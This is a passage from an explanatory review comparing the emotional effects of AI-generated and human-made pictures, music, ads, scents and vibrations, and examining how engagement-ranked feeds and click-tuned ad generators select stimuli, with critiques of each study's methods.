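| Sadness | 4.96 | 5.17 | −0.10 |
| Anger | 4.80 | 5.06 | −0.14 |
| Disgust | 5.10 | 5.39 | −0.14 |
| All twelve categories | 4.75 | 4.67 | 0.03 |

Overall, the two kinds of picture were almost equally effective. A more cautious analysis, which allows for chance in the choice of pictures, puts the overall difference between −0.17 and 0.28 points. Behnke and colleagues also asked participants to compare pictures side by side. When people said that one picture moved them a little more or a little less than the other, their earlier ratings of the intended emotion differed by about 0.32 points on average. Every plausible overall difference is smaller than that, which is fairly good evidence that the average gap is too small for people to notice.

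The results varied by emotion, however. Generated pictures did better at evoking most pleasant emotions and worse at evoking anger, disgust and sadness. Behnke and colleagues attribute the weaker negative pictures to the generators' safety filters, which blocked injuries and violence and, in the early attempts, even ordinary street fights. Some later generators had looser filters, and the team used them to make strongly disgusting pictures. If they are right, the weakness comes from company policy, and a less restricted model would not have it. But nobody tested this directly by giving the same request to a model with and without its filter.

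The generated images' advantage on pleasant emotions may also come mostly from sharper pictures and better-looking people, rather than from how well the generators convey emotion. Some of the standard photographs date from the 1980s and 1990s and have low resolution and old-fashioned clothes, so they are not hard to beat. The researchers also noticed that the generators made nearly every face very attractive and had trouble making one that wasn't.

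The team also repaired hands and faces, removed an extra medal from a winner's neck, and used their own judgment to pick the 20 best pictures in each category. The result therefore applies to generated pictures that people have carefully edited and selected. Unedited first attempts might do worse.

In a rough test of tailoring from the same project, Behnke and colleagues made versions of the pictures for six broad cultural regions. About 1,000 people rated some pictures that matched their own region and some that didn't. Matching raised ratings of the intended emotion from 4.61 to 4.70 (d = 0.05), a difference much too small for people to notice. Tailoring pictures to one person's measured reactions could have a larger effect than tailoring them to a region, but this result gives no reason to expect a large gain from changing the faces and clothing in them.

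In *Attention, Emotion, and Authenticity*, 136 graphic design students looked at human-made visuals for about 7.0 seconds on average and at AI-generated ones for about 4.9. Facial-analysis software recorded stronger but less stable emotional reactions to the AI-generated visuals. Viewing time had almost no correlation with emotional reactions (−0.015). A company that optimized for viewing time would therefore have picked the human-made visuals, while one that optimized for facial reactions might have picked the AI-generated ones. Design students may look at pictures differently from other people.

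### Pictures that suggest cold or pain

Advertisers often use pictures to evoke other senses. Ice cubes in a glass suggest cold, which may make a thirsty viewer want the drink more. In *Sense it with your eyes*, Aghazadeh, Malakouti and Kovashka (2026) studied whether image generators can make such advertisements on request. They started with 670 real advertisements, 420 for products and 250 for public causes. Twelve trained annotators marked which of 96 sensations each advertisement evoked, how strongly, and through which details.

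The researchers then built an automatic measure called SenseScore. One model describes the picture in words, and a second model estimates how likely a sensation is to follow from that description. They trained the second model on pairs of sensations that an annotator had ranked for the same picture. On new advertisements, SenseScore agreed well with the annotators about which of two sensations was stronger, scoring 0.80 for real advertisements and 0.68 for generated ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

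Aghazadeh and colleagues also built a system that revises its own pictures. One program proposes edits, such as adding frost to a bottle, and a second turns the proposals into an instruction for an image editor. A third checks the new picture for glitches and checks whether it conveys the advertiser's message and the intended sensation. The cycle repeats, without human viewers, until the third program finds no problem or the programs' conversation reaches its maximum length.

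Generated advertisements scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on SenseScore, while real ones averaged 0.83. Aghazadeh and colleagues attribute the gap to exaggeration. Asked for a chewing gum advertisement that conveys freezing cold, a generator tends to fill the image with ice and snow and leave out the gum. For several generators, the fit between picture and message improved as the sensation grew stronger, then got worse. The self-revising system avoided some of this and scored highest on sensation, message and persuasiveness.

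Software produced all three scores. The annotators judged which sensation a picture evokes, but nobody measured whether viewers felt colder, wanted the gum or bought it. The persuasion score rose from 0.56 for one ordinary generator to 0.62 for the self-revising system built on it, but there is no way to convert that gain into a sales figure. A picture of nothing but ice also doesn't sell gum, so an art director might deliberately choose an image that scored 0.83 over one that scored 0.99.

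### Soundtracks and mood music

In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) showed 88 people the same 14 short videos with different soundtracks. The videos included a wildlife film, a car promotion and an ice cream advertisement. One group of 29 heard human-composed film music. Another 29 heard music that the generator Stable Audio had made from keywords about each video, and the remaining 30 heard music it had made from target levels of valence and arousal.

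Average reported valence was 5.4 or 5.5 out of 9 in every group, so the generated music made the videos neither more nor less pleasant than the human music did. People who heard generated music reported more arousal, at 5.40 and 5.56 against 4.93 for the human music (effect sizes of about 0.2 and 0.3). They also found the generated music less familiar.

The bodily measures conflict. Pupils, which widen with arousal, were 0.12 to 0.18 millimeters wider with generated music than with human music. Skin resistance, which falls as arousal makes people sweat, was highest in the group that heard the keyword music, so that group seemed more aroused than the human-music group by its pupils but less aroused by its skin. Blinking differed between the two kinds of generated music, but not between either kind and the human music. Fišer and colleagues acknowledge that their bodily results may be ambiguous.

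Some of this could come from differences between the groups. Resting pupil size and skin resistance vary a lot from person to person, and each person heard only one kind of music. Judging by the size of the test statistics, the analysis also seems to count every video as a separate observation, although one person's 14 reactions are bound to be similar. If so, the reported p-values, most of them below 0.001, are too small.

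The human music was also at a disadvantage because no composer had watched the videos. The researchers chose excerpts from a database of 110 pieces of film music, picking those whose emotional ratings were closest to the ratings ten people had given the silent videos. The keyword music was generated from descriptions of what each video showed, and viewers thought it fit the videos best. This suggests that an early-2024 generator was competitive with stock music. Music composed for the videos would be harder to match, though today's generators would also do better.

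Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Exploring listeners' perceptions of AI-generated and human-composed music for functional emotional applications*, made the comparison fairer to the composer by giving a professional and the generator Suno the same two briefs, one for calming music and one for upbeat music. Then 152 people listened to a minute of each of the four pieces and said, for each brief, which piece they preferred and which better conveyed the intended mood.

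| | Chose the AI piece | Chose the human piece |
|---|---|---|
| Calm: preferred | 92 | 49 |
| Calm: more effective | 69 | 69 |
| Upbeat: preferred | 64 | 83 |
| Upbeat: more effective | 34 | 110 |

The composer easily beat the machine on upbeat music and tied with it on calm music. Listeners preferred the machine's calm piece by almost two to one but thought the two pieces equally calming. This difference between liking and effectiveness matters for tuning a generator. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri criticize MusicRL, a music generator tuned on listeners' feedback, for relying on a single rating that mixed sound quality, fit to the request and general appeal. A system tuned on a rating like that could become more likable without becoming better at calming people.

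However, the experiment used only one piece of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of who made the music from the effect of the particular piece. The upbeat result may mean that this composer wrote a better tune than Suno produced on its first try, and another composer or a second try might reverse it. The study also involved an interested party, Myndstream, the wellness music company that employs Ray Chaudhuri and provided the human pieces. MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* discloses that Myndstream supported the research with a gift and that its head of music wrote the briefs.

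The experiment also did not establish that either kind of music changed how people felt afterwards. Anxiety scores fell for 74 listeners, rose for 50 and stayed the same for 28. Everyone had heard all four pieces by then, so nobody can tell which piece, if any, caused the changes.

### Video advertisements

*Minds Versus Codes* (Shitova, Kabalska and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-generated video advertisements matched human-made ones at evoking emotion and sometimes outperformed them. The researchers recorded EEG and eye movements from 20 students who watched both kinds, then interviewed the students. The results contradicted the researchers' proposal that machine-made advertisements would make viewers analyze instead of feel. Students described surprise, fascination and empathy, and those who had doubted that AI could be emotionally authentic changed their minds after watching.

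An experiment with twenty people can show that a method works and that such reactions occur, but not that two kinds of advertisement are equally moving. Even if every student watched both kinds, an experiment of this size has only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2). If it found an average difference of exactly zero, the true difference could still be almost half a standard deviation in either direction. Shitova and colleagues say they wanted preliminary insights and a workable procedure, not conclusions about consumers in general.

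Adding more students would solve only part of the problem. Advertisements differ in story, pace, music and brand, so an experiment also needs many AI-made and many human-made advertisements before researchers can draw conclusions about AI and human work in general. The interviews can suggest why someone reacted as they did, which an EEG recording can't. But students who know that a study is about AI may notice what the researchers hope to hear, and a change of mind in an interview is weak evidence of a lasting change in attitude.

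### Scent

A picture generator can learn from billions of digital pictures. Smells have no digital form, so a scent designer first needs a model that links molecules to odors. In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (2023), Brian Lee and colleagues trained one on about 5,000 molecules that perfumery catalogues describe with words such as "fruity" or "musty". The model treats a molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds. It describes each atom with a few numbers, then repeatedly updates them using the numbers of neighboring atoms, so that they also represent the atom's surroundings. Finally, it combines the numbers for all the atoms and estimates how well each of 138 odor words applies to the molecule.

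Lee and colleagues tested the model on 400 molecules it had not seen, with a panel of 15 trained people. For 53 percent of the molecules, the model came closer to the panel's average description than the typical panelist did. Like models that predict brain scans, it is therefore a good guide to what a group will perceive but does not capture individual differences.

How people describe an odor is related to how it makes them feel, but the two are different. In an earlier project, published by Andreas Keller and colleagues in 2017, 49 people rated 476 molecules, and teams competed to predict the ratings from chemical structure. The best models predicted pleasantness well, so valence depends partly on molecular structure. But most perfumes contain dozens of ingredients, which can mask or change one another, and the dose matters too. Indole smells floral when faint and fecal when strong. Memories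 also affect people's responses in ways that no chemical model can predict. The same disinfectant may remind one person of a clean kitchen and another of a hospital.

Generative perfume systems mostly work with formulas. Philyra, which IBM developed with the fragrance company Symrise, learned from Symrise's archive of past formulas and proposed new combinations of ingredients. A perfumer adjusted its proposals before the Brazilian company O Boticário began selling two of the resulting perfumes in 2019. A more recent system, from Takamichi Nakamoto's group in Tokyo, starts from words that describe odors. It generates a chemical fingerprint that should match the words, then calculates which mixture of essential oils comes closest to that fingerprint. People sniff the mixture to check whether it fits the words.

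None of this work compared how much machine-designed scents and perfumers' scents change people's mood. The shop experiments are still the best available comparison. They used scents that people had chosen and found small average effects.

Delivering scents is the main obstacle to further progress. A screen can show nearly any color by mixing three lights, because the eye has three types of color receptor. The nose has about 400 types of receptor, and nobody has found a small set of primary smells from which a device could mix the rest. A scent device therefore has to store chemicals, which run out. It also has to get them to the nose at the right strength and clear them away before the next smell.

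Inventors have run into these difficulties since at least 1960, when a system called Smell-O-Vision pumped odors to cinema seats during the film *Scent of Mystery*. Around 2000, the company DigiScents planned a computer accessory with a cartridge of 128 odors but closed before selling it. Engineers in Hong Kong have since made a wearable device that warms scented wax to release up to nine smells, which is enough for a virtual garden but gives an optimizer very little to choose from.

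Scent is also slow to tune because it is slow to deliver. If each trial takes one minute, including the time to clear the air, collecting 1,000 ratings would take nearly 17 hours, and people get used to smells well before that. A music app with enough users can collect 1,000 reactions in seconds, without shipping them anything. For now, scent that adapts to people is more plausible in a hotel lobby or a car, where somebody can install a dispenser, than on a phone.

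### Vibration

Vibration is easy to deliver, since most phones, watches and game controllers contain a motor, but data is scarce because few people record vibrations and describe them in words. So developers adapt sounds, which are also vibrations. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 hertz, but their skin detects them only up to about 1,000 and is most sensitive near 250. A conversion program therefore keeps a sound's rhythm and changes in loudness, and moves its energy into the range that skin can feel. Thunder becomes a long rumble that fades, and a ticking clock becomes a series of taps.

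Youjin Sung and colleagues used this method in *HapticGen* (2025), a system that makes vibrations from written descriptions. They converted 335,000 labeled sound recordings into vibrations and trained a generator on them. Expert designers then typed requests and rated the resulting vibrations, and the researchers trained the model further on those ratings. HapticGen is one of the few systems in which people's reactions changed the generator itself, although the reactions came from experts judging quality rather than from an audience whose feelings the system was trying to change.

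In a comparison with 32 users, HapticGen did better than a system that generated a sound first and then converted it into vibrations. Users found HapticGen's vibrations more realistic, among other improvements. The comparison didn't include vibrations made by a human designer for the same descriptions, so it doesn't show whether HapticGen matches a professional. It also measured the quality of the experience, not changes in mood.

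Research on the emotional effect of vibration has mostly used patterns that people designed. In *Emotional responses of tactile icons* (2015), Yongjae Yoo and colleagues varied the strength, frequency, length and shape of simple vibrations and asked people to rate their valence and arousal. Stronger vibrations were generally more arousing. A generator could therefore raise arousal without any training by making vibrations stronger, but this would soon become annoying. Valence is harder to control with a single motor, and what a buzz means depends heavily on who the phone's owner expects a message from.

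Emotion ratings may also be the wrong measure for touch, since vibration made people in Hadi and Valenzuela's experiments walk more without changing their mood.

### When people know that a machine made it

People often rate work lower once they hear that AI made it. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the effect of the picture from the effect of the label. In it, 817 American adults viewed professional-looking portraits, half of them AI-generated and half real photographs of the same people, and some participants were told that the portrait was AI-generated. Participants rated the generated portraits higher in quality than the photographs, but rated a portrait lower if they had been told that AI made it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports a similar penalty for writing, which persisted even when researchers tried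 to reduce it.

People can think less of a picture, poem or song because a machine made it and still be moved by it just as much. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's music experiment measured both listeners' opinions and their feelings. One group saw correct labels for whether a human or AI made the music, one saw the labels swapped, and one saw no labels.

Labels seem to have affected which calm piece people preferred. The AI-made piece was the choice of 21 of 51 listeners when it was correctly labelled as AI-made, and of 36 of 50 when it was labelled as human-made. A gap this large would be unlikely if labels had no effect (p ≈ 0.002 in a simple test), though it is the most striking of several comparisons in the data. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri report no significant effect of labels on preference, but they describe testing for a single effect across calm and upbeat music together.

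The group without labels fits the same pattern. Of its 51 members, 35 preferred the machine's calm piece, and 40 wrongly thought a person had composed it. So in both groups that mostly believed the piece was human-made, about 70 percent preferred it. The unlabeled group's beliefs are weaker evidence than the false labels, because people may assume that a person wrote whichever piece they like better.

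The effect on feelings is much less clear. The emotions listeners reported mostly did not depend on the labels. The one hint of an effect was that listeners found the composer's upbeat piece more energizing than the machine's when they saw correct labels or none, but the difference was not significant among those who saw false labels. The published analysis gives little support to MIT Media Lab's stronger claim that listeners were frequently more moved by a piece when they believed a person had composed it.

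Many earlier experiments played human-composed music to everyone and told some listeners that AI had made it. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) points out that this method leaves out music that a machine actually made. The method measures prejudice cleanly because the sound never changes, but it can't detect whether something slightly wrong in machine-made music itself puts people off. Fišer and colleagues note that people often find AI-generated media uncanny, meaning eerie or faintly uncomfortable. Listeners can react this way without any label, and better generators may prevent that reaction. The prejudice could remain even then, or it could fade as people get used to machine-made work, as Shitova and colleagues' interviews suggest.

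## What happens when advertising systems and feeds select stimuli by their results?

Laboratory comparisons of machine-made and human-made stimuli usually rely on between twenty and a thousand volunteers. A shopping site or video feed gets that many reactions in minutes, and its software can use them to decide what the next visitor sees. Most such systems aim to increase *engagement*, meaning clicks, viewing time, comments and other signs of use. Strong feelings often keep people watching, so a system that measures only viewing time can end up favoring emotional material even if no one intended it.

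### Two edits of one video

Suppose a travel company uploads two edits of a 30-second film about a mountain road, with the same shots and words. One edit has soft guitar and natural colors, and the other has low, pulsing strings and a colder, darker picture. People watch the guitar edit for 12.0 seconds on average and the strings edit for 13.2.

The platform starts by showing each edit to half of the viewers. Every hour it multiplies each edit's share of the traffic by its average viewing time, then rescales the shares to total 100 percent. The strings edit gets 52 percent of the traffic after one hour, 91 percent after a day and 99 percent after two days, although average viewing time across both edits rises by less than 5 percent, from 12.6 seconds to almost 13.2.

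The platform's records don't show whether the strings made people uneasy, whether the music or the color kept them watching longer, or whether they stayed because the dark picture was harder to make out.

A difference this small is easy to miss in a laboratory. If viewing times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the effect size is d = 0.12, about the same as the pooled effect of scent on shoppers' intentions and spending. The guitar version would come out ahead by chance about one time in five with 100 viewers per edit, but less than one time in 200 with 1,000. A large platform can therefore exploit effects that most published experiments are too small to detect.

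### Ranking posts and making them

In the example, people made both edits and the platform only divided the traffic. Social media feeds mostly work this way. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, such as replying or lingering on it for two minutes. A ranking algorithm can show the guitar edit to fewer people, but it can't produce a third edit with even darker strings. Somebody has to post one, and the people who post have their own tastes and reputations.

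That limit goes away when the same company also runs the generator. The company can make the missing edit, or fifty versions that differ only in tempo, and feed the viewing data directly back into the generator. *Diffusion Models in Recommendation Systems* (2025), a survey of image generators in recommender systems, describes several such links. In one, a model predicts which generated product pictures people will click, and engineers retrain the generator on the best ones.

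Outside researchers can check a ranked feed against a plain list of recent posts from the accounts a person follows, but they have no equivalent list for a feed of pictures generated for that person.

Feeds made up entirely of generated video already exist. Meta opened one called Vibes in September 2025, and OpenAI released its Sora app with a similar feed a few days later. In both, users wrote the prompts and the ranking determined who else saw each video, so the feeds selected among generated videos rather than tuning them. There is little public evidence about how these feeds affect people's feelings.

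Advertising may also become harder to distinguish from other content. *DiffAuction* (Su, Si and Wang, 2026) proposes letting several advertisers bid for prominence inside a single generated image. An AI model would score how likely each brand's appearance is to attract clicks. Su and colleagues compared the model's scores with the judgments of ten trained annotators on 1,000 images, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect on customers.

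### What engagement ranking did to Twitter users

The audit by Milli and colleagues is among the best evidence on how engagement ranking affects feelings, although it mostly concerns text. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

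| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Compared with chronological tweets, ranked tweets also made readers feel slightly more anxious (by 0.12 standard deviations), sad (0.09) and happy (0.12). The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because happy users should be more likely to come back, but only the prediction about happiness was right.

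Because both sets of tweets came from the same person's Twitter, the result isn't simply due to angry people following angry accounts. But participants rated tweets one at a time in a survey, and anger at one tweet may not last until the next. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm for up to three months had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

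The audit also didn't separate words from pictures. As a check, GPT-4 labeled the tweets using their text alone, and the emotions that authors expressed showed broadly the same pattern, so the words evidently carried much of the emotion. The experiment doesn't show whether a video feed would amplify music and faces in the same way, more strongly or hardly at all.

### Advertisements retuned on clicks

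Some advertising systems go further than most feeds by returning customers' reactions to the software that makes the pictures. *Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. The system edits existing advertisements instead of making new ones from scratch.

A vision-language model described more than 550,000 advertisements using 51 attributes, such as composition and copywriting. Statistical tests found that 28 of these attributes were associated with the *click-through rate*, the share of showings that lead to a click. GPT-5.5 then compared pairs of advertisements for the same product and suggested how to improve the one with fewer clicks. A smaller model learned from about 100,000 of these examples to suggest edits without seeing the advertisement that got more clicks.

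The second stage used new reactions. The small model proposed several edits for each advertisement, an image generator carried them out, and staff reviewed the results before shoppers saw them. Clicks then identified a winner and a loser among the edits. From 68,704 such pairs, training increased

log(new probability of winner / old probability of winner) − log(new probability of loser / old probability of loser).

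Suppose the model originally had a 2 percent chance of proposing each edit. If training raises the winner to 3 percent and lowers the loser to 1 percent, the expression rises from 0 to about 1.1. Zhang and colleagues also penalized the model when it gave different probabilities to the same suggestions in a different order. Without this penalty, the model might learn that winning suggestions happen to mention the background first.

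In a one-week test with about 20 million showings, the edited advertisements got 6.86 percent more clicks than the originals. JD.com's click data may not account for most of this gain, because editing suggestions from Gemini, a general-purpose model, produced a gain of 5.52 percent. The 1.34-point difference could be due to chance, depending on how many showings each system received.

Another oddity is that the standard training method, without the penalty for order, gained only 0.68 percent. Either the penalty has a very large effect or something else differed between the systems, so the experiment needs repeating. Because the edits could change the advertising copy as well as the picture, the result is weak evidence about non-verbal influence.

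*CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier system that tuned its generator using a model that predicts users' click preferences, rather than real clicks. Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of such models at only about 58 percent, so they paid for real clicks.

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), also at JD.com, tailor advertisements to individual customers in *Design Your Ad*. They assembled the click histories of 1,145,371 users, who had clicked on more than sixteen advertisements each on average. Their system selects a user's past clicks on similar products, filters out features that seem irrelevant, and generates a picture and text for a new product. A customer who has clicked on lipstick against pink backgrounds might see another cosmetic against pink. The researchers score the system by how closely its output resembles an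 advertisement the customer clicked on. A high score shows that the system can predict a customer's taste, but not that tailored advertisements would sell more.

An Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company provides a fairer comparison with human work. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura combined an image generator with two networks, one to predict clicks and one to predict whether a picture suited the brand. The system learned from live results as it searched for better pictures. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that the system's pictures averaged a click-through rate of 0.98 percent, compared with 0.65 percent for a professional designer's pictures and 0.78 percent for those from an AI system that optimized only for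 beauty.

The beauty comparison suggests that learning from clicks did more than make the pictures attractive. But in a second test 18 months later, the system's relative lead over human work fell from about 50 percent to about 4 percent (3.38 percent against 3.24 percent). The drop has several possible explanations. Daviet and Nishimura hadn't retrained the system, the season was different, and the company had a new human-made campaign. The first test may also have compared the system with one designer's unusually weak work.

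### A generator tuned on ratings

*Picture perfect* (Heitmann, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of tuning on what people say they feel. In it, marketing researchers tuned the open-source image generator Stable Diffusion on consumers' reactions to car advertisements. Their working paper, *Automated Alignment* (Jansen, Heitmann and colleagues, 2024), describes the training at greater length.

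The researchers collected 211,429 online advertisements, of which 543 were distinct car advertisements. At least five people rated each of these on attention, interest, liking and intention to buy. The researchers trained the generator on the top-rated advertisements and on product shots of the Polestar 3, an electric car. They paired each group of images with a meaningless string of letters, so that typing the string for "high interest" would later produce images with the features that group shared. To keep the generator able to produce ordinary cars, they also penalized it for departing from the way it depicted them before this training.

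People's reactions determined which pictures the generator learned from, but the researchers didn't retrain it on reactions to its own output.

Miller (2026) reports in *Can AI Design a Better Ad?* that real advertisements averaged 3.79 out of 7 across the four measures, while generated ones averaged 4.55. Of the 50 generated advertisements, 47 scored above the average real one. The best real advertisement scored above the average generated one but slightly below the best generated one.

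The working paper also shows what happened when the researchers tuned the generator on one reaction at a time.

| Advertisements | Attention | Interest | Liking | Intention to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on attention | 4.47 | 4.71 | 4.78 | 4.05 |
| Tuned on interest | 4.71 | 4.69 | 4.82 | 4.10 |
| Tuned on liking | 4.54 | 4.65 | 4.88 | 4.40 |
| Tuned on intention to buy | 4.47 | 4.43 | 4.75 | 4.03 |
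| Real Polestar advertisements | 3.43 | 3.82 | 4.27 | 3.66 |

Only the version tuned on liking scored highest on the reaction it was tuned for. The version tuned on intention to buy produced the lowest intention to buy of the four. None of these differences between tuned versions was statistically significant. The generator seems to have learned to make a generally appealing car advertisement rather than learning what produces each reaction.

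Some of the advantage over real advertisements may come from the comparison itself. Miller reports that the researchers removed the text from the real advertisements before people rated them, and a designer would probably have composed a picture differently if it hadn't been planned around a slogan. The statements also referred to "the product in this advertisement", so people who liked the look of the Polestar could have rated its advertisements higher than a rival's. The lead in intention to buy wasn't quite significant against real Polestar advertisements, and the researchers didn't measure actual purchases.

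Jansen and colleagues could make generated advertisements look more rugged or more luxurious by adding Flickr photographs tagged with those qualities, but combining the two lowered ruggedness from 4.90 to 4.39 and luxury from 5.43 to 4.46. According to Miller, the published study also found that generated advertisements did not match human ones when a product needed to stand out through surprise. An idea from Jansen and colleagues might explain this. Generators are good at averaging, and people tend to like typical pictures because they are easy to take in. A generator that has learned what successful advertisements have in common would then make advertisements that people like but that seldom surprise them.

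Other comparisons of AI-made and human-made advertisements give conflicting results, though most don't involve tuning on reactions. Peruta (2026), in *Research*, reports that AI-generated advertisements did worse than human-made ones among 3,000 American consumers, even when people couldn't tell the two apart. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes work in which advertisements made entirely by AI did best, but telling people that AI was used cut clicks by 31.5 percent. *AI in disguise* draws on more than two million daily records from an advertising platform that gave its customers a free image generator. Many customers already ran several versions of an advertisement in one campaign to see which worked best. A business that does this with generated images is running a simple selection loop, even if it never changes the generator.

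### Gambling posts and birthday wishes

Outside controlled tests, researchers can see what people post and how others respond, but it is much harder to work out what caused what.

In *Synthetic Seduction*, Giglietto, Terenzi and colleagues (2026) studied 223 public Facebook groups that promoted online gambling in a coordinated way. The groups' pictures showed luxury cars, women in lingerie, countdown clocks and screenshots of payments to supposed winners. Some looked AI-generated, such as one of a giant shark rising from the sea around a slot machine. The groups averaged 2,121 posts a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 280,952 a month afterwards.

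The second number is probably too low. The chapter also gives a median of 800,000 posts a month for the later period, which covers 22 months. If that median is right, at least half of those months had 800,000 posts or more, so the average can't be below 400,000. Some months exceeded 10 million. The rise was very large by any of these figures, but there are good reasons not to attribute it to generated images.

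The researchers' monitoring system looked for coordinated accounts between October 2023 and August 2024, so it picked out groups that were busy at that time. Groups chosen this way will tend to show less activity in 2019, and some may not have existed then, regardless of any changes in AI. The rise in posting also matches ChatGPT's launch only loosely, since ChatGPT began as a text tool and the sharpest break in the posting trend came in July 2023. Software that automatically reposts old pictures could produce the same trend, and the 10,671 posts the researchers could download contained only 2,323 distinct images.

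Giglietto and colleagues caution that the timing doesn't establish causation. They also judged whether images were AI-made from visual features such as smooth surfaces and improbable arrangements, and couldn't trace how the style changed over time.

Even if AI did cause the flood of posts, that would show an effect on the people posting, not on the people who saw the posts. One picture of women at a casino table had 4.3 million views, 160 reactions and about 1,100 comments. Nobody measured whether its viewers gambled more than people who saw an ordinary photograph or no picture. The picture also promised free play in large letters, which might attract gamblers whatever image was behind the text.

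Setionago (2026), in *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive*, reports on a smaller study of the audience, in which Márk Miskolczi analyzed 146 apparently AI-generated images from 12 Facebook pages and 8,922 comments on them. The images showed subjects such as lonely old people, neglected children and remarkable achievements. Birthday wishes made up 22 percent of the comments, encouragement 20 percent and religious messages 17 percent. Many people wrote as though the person in the picture were real.

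Miskolczi had no comparison group, so the study could not establish that the images caused people to comment. Someone who writes "Happy birthday" may be answering a caption about a forgotten birthday, and might have written the same under a real photograph. The sample also leaves out everyone who scrolled past, and some commenters may have been joking. Miskolczi inferred people's mental shortcuts from their comments and did not test them. To isolate the effect of the image, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to see the same caption with a generated picture, a real photograph or no picture.

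Neither study shows a generator learning from reactions. But Facebook's ranking can take comments into account, so if a page's operators post whatever drew the most birthday wishes last week, they are running a crude closed loop by hand.

### Do people simply choose what they enjoy?

Defenders of engagement ranking reasonably argue that people aren't forced to watch, and that their behavior may show what they like more accurately than their survey answers do. Someone who says they want documentaries but watches dance videos every night probably likes dance videos. If darker string music holds viewers for longer, it may have made the film better.

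The Twitter audit gives this reply some support. Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, but they wanted its political tweets less, and the algorithm had amplified anger most in those political tweets. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the service. For political material at least, what people engage with seems to differ from what they say they want.

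Following stated preferences has drawbacks too, because people may sincerely want a feed that is bad for them in a different way. When the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted, anger and anxiety fell and happiness rose. But the new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility toward that side stayed about the same.

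Evidence on regret weakens the defenders' case. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave people a tool for limiting their future phone use. Those who got it cut their use of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and similar apps by about 16 percent, although nobody paid them to. Using a model, the economists attribute 31 percent of social media use to self-control problems. In another experiment, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month if their classmates stayed on it, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Apparently, many students used TikTok because others did, and would have been happier if it had not existed.

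These experiments show that heavy use is weak evidence of enjoyment, but they tested whole apps, so they can't show that people regret the effects of music, color or any other non-verbal feature. The reply is even weaker for advertisements, since few people visit a shopping site to look at them, and people may click out of curiosity or by accident.

The reply also depends on people having had a choice between the stimuli. Viewers of the mountain film could stop watching, but none knew there was a version with guitar. The platform could find out more by showing some viewers both edits, asking which they would rather have seen, and asking the next day whether the time was well spent. If most still picked the strings, the extra 1.2 seconds would be a fair sign of what they like.

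## Does the same message persuade more when it is spoken or shown?

JD.com's tests of edited advertisements didn't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the words. Researchers can separate them by keeping the words fixed. For example, a chatbot could write 200 words in favor of a higher minimum wage. One group would read them, a second would hear a synthetic voice say them, and a third would watch a generated face say them over soft music. If the third group changed its mind more than the first, the extra effect would come from the voice, the face or the music. It need not come through emotion, though. Viewers may take in more of the argument because a recording plays every word, while readers can skim.

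Many comparisons of media also change the words. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30- to 60-second videos of human advocates with typed AI conversations that could last about eight minutes. This comparison can't isolate the effect of video because the arguments, their length and the chance to reply also differed, though it is a reasonable way to compare an AI campaign with an ordinary one.

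Keeping the words fixed is harder in a live conversation. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that adds an animated face to a commercial voice assistant. It captures the assistant's audio and moves the face to match, so researchers can show the face to some people and hide it from others without altering the assistant. The assistant's words may still differ between the two groups, because people may say different things to a face and the assistant responds to what they say.

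### Political videos and their transcripts

The largest test that kept the words the same used recorded clips made by people. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans in total. The first used 48 professionally made political advertisements, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each clip, a participant watched the video, read a transcript or got no message. The transcript gave every spoken word and described the important visuals, so readers received nearly the same information as viewers.

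Participants then answered questions on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher the video group scored than the transcript group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event really happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 (could be zero) | 0.01 (could be zero) |

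Viewers were noticeably more likely than readers to believe that, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders had really called for free public college, but only slightly more likely to agree with him. The difference in agreement was 0.08 standard deviations, which means that a random viewer would agree more strongly than a random reader about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if video made no difference.

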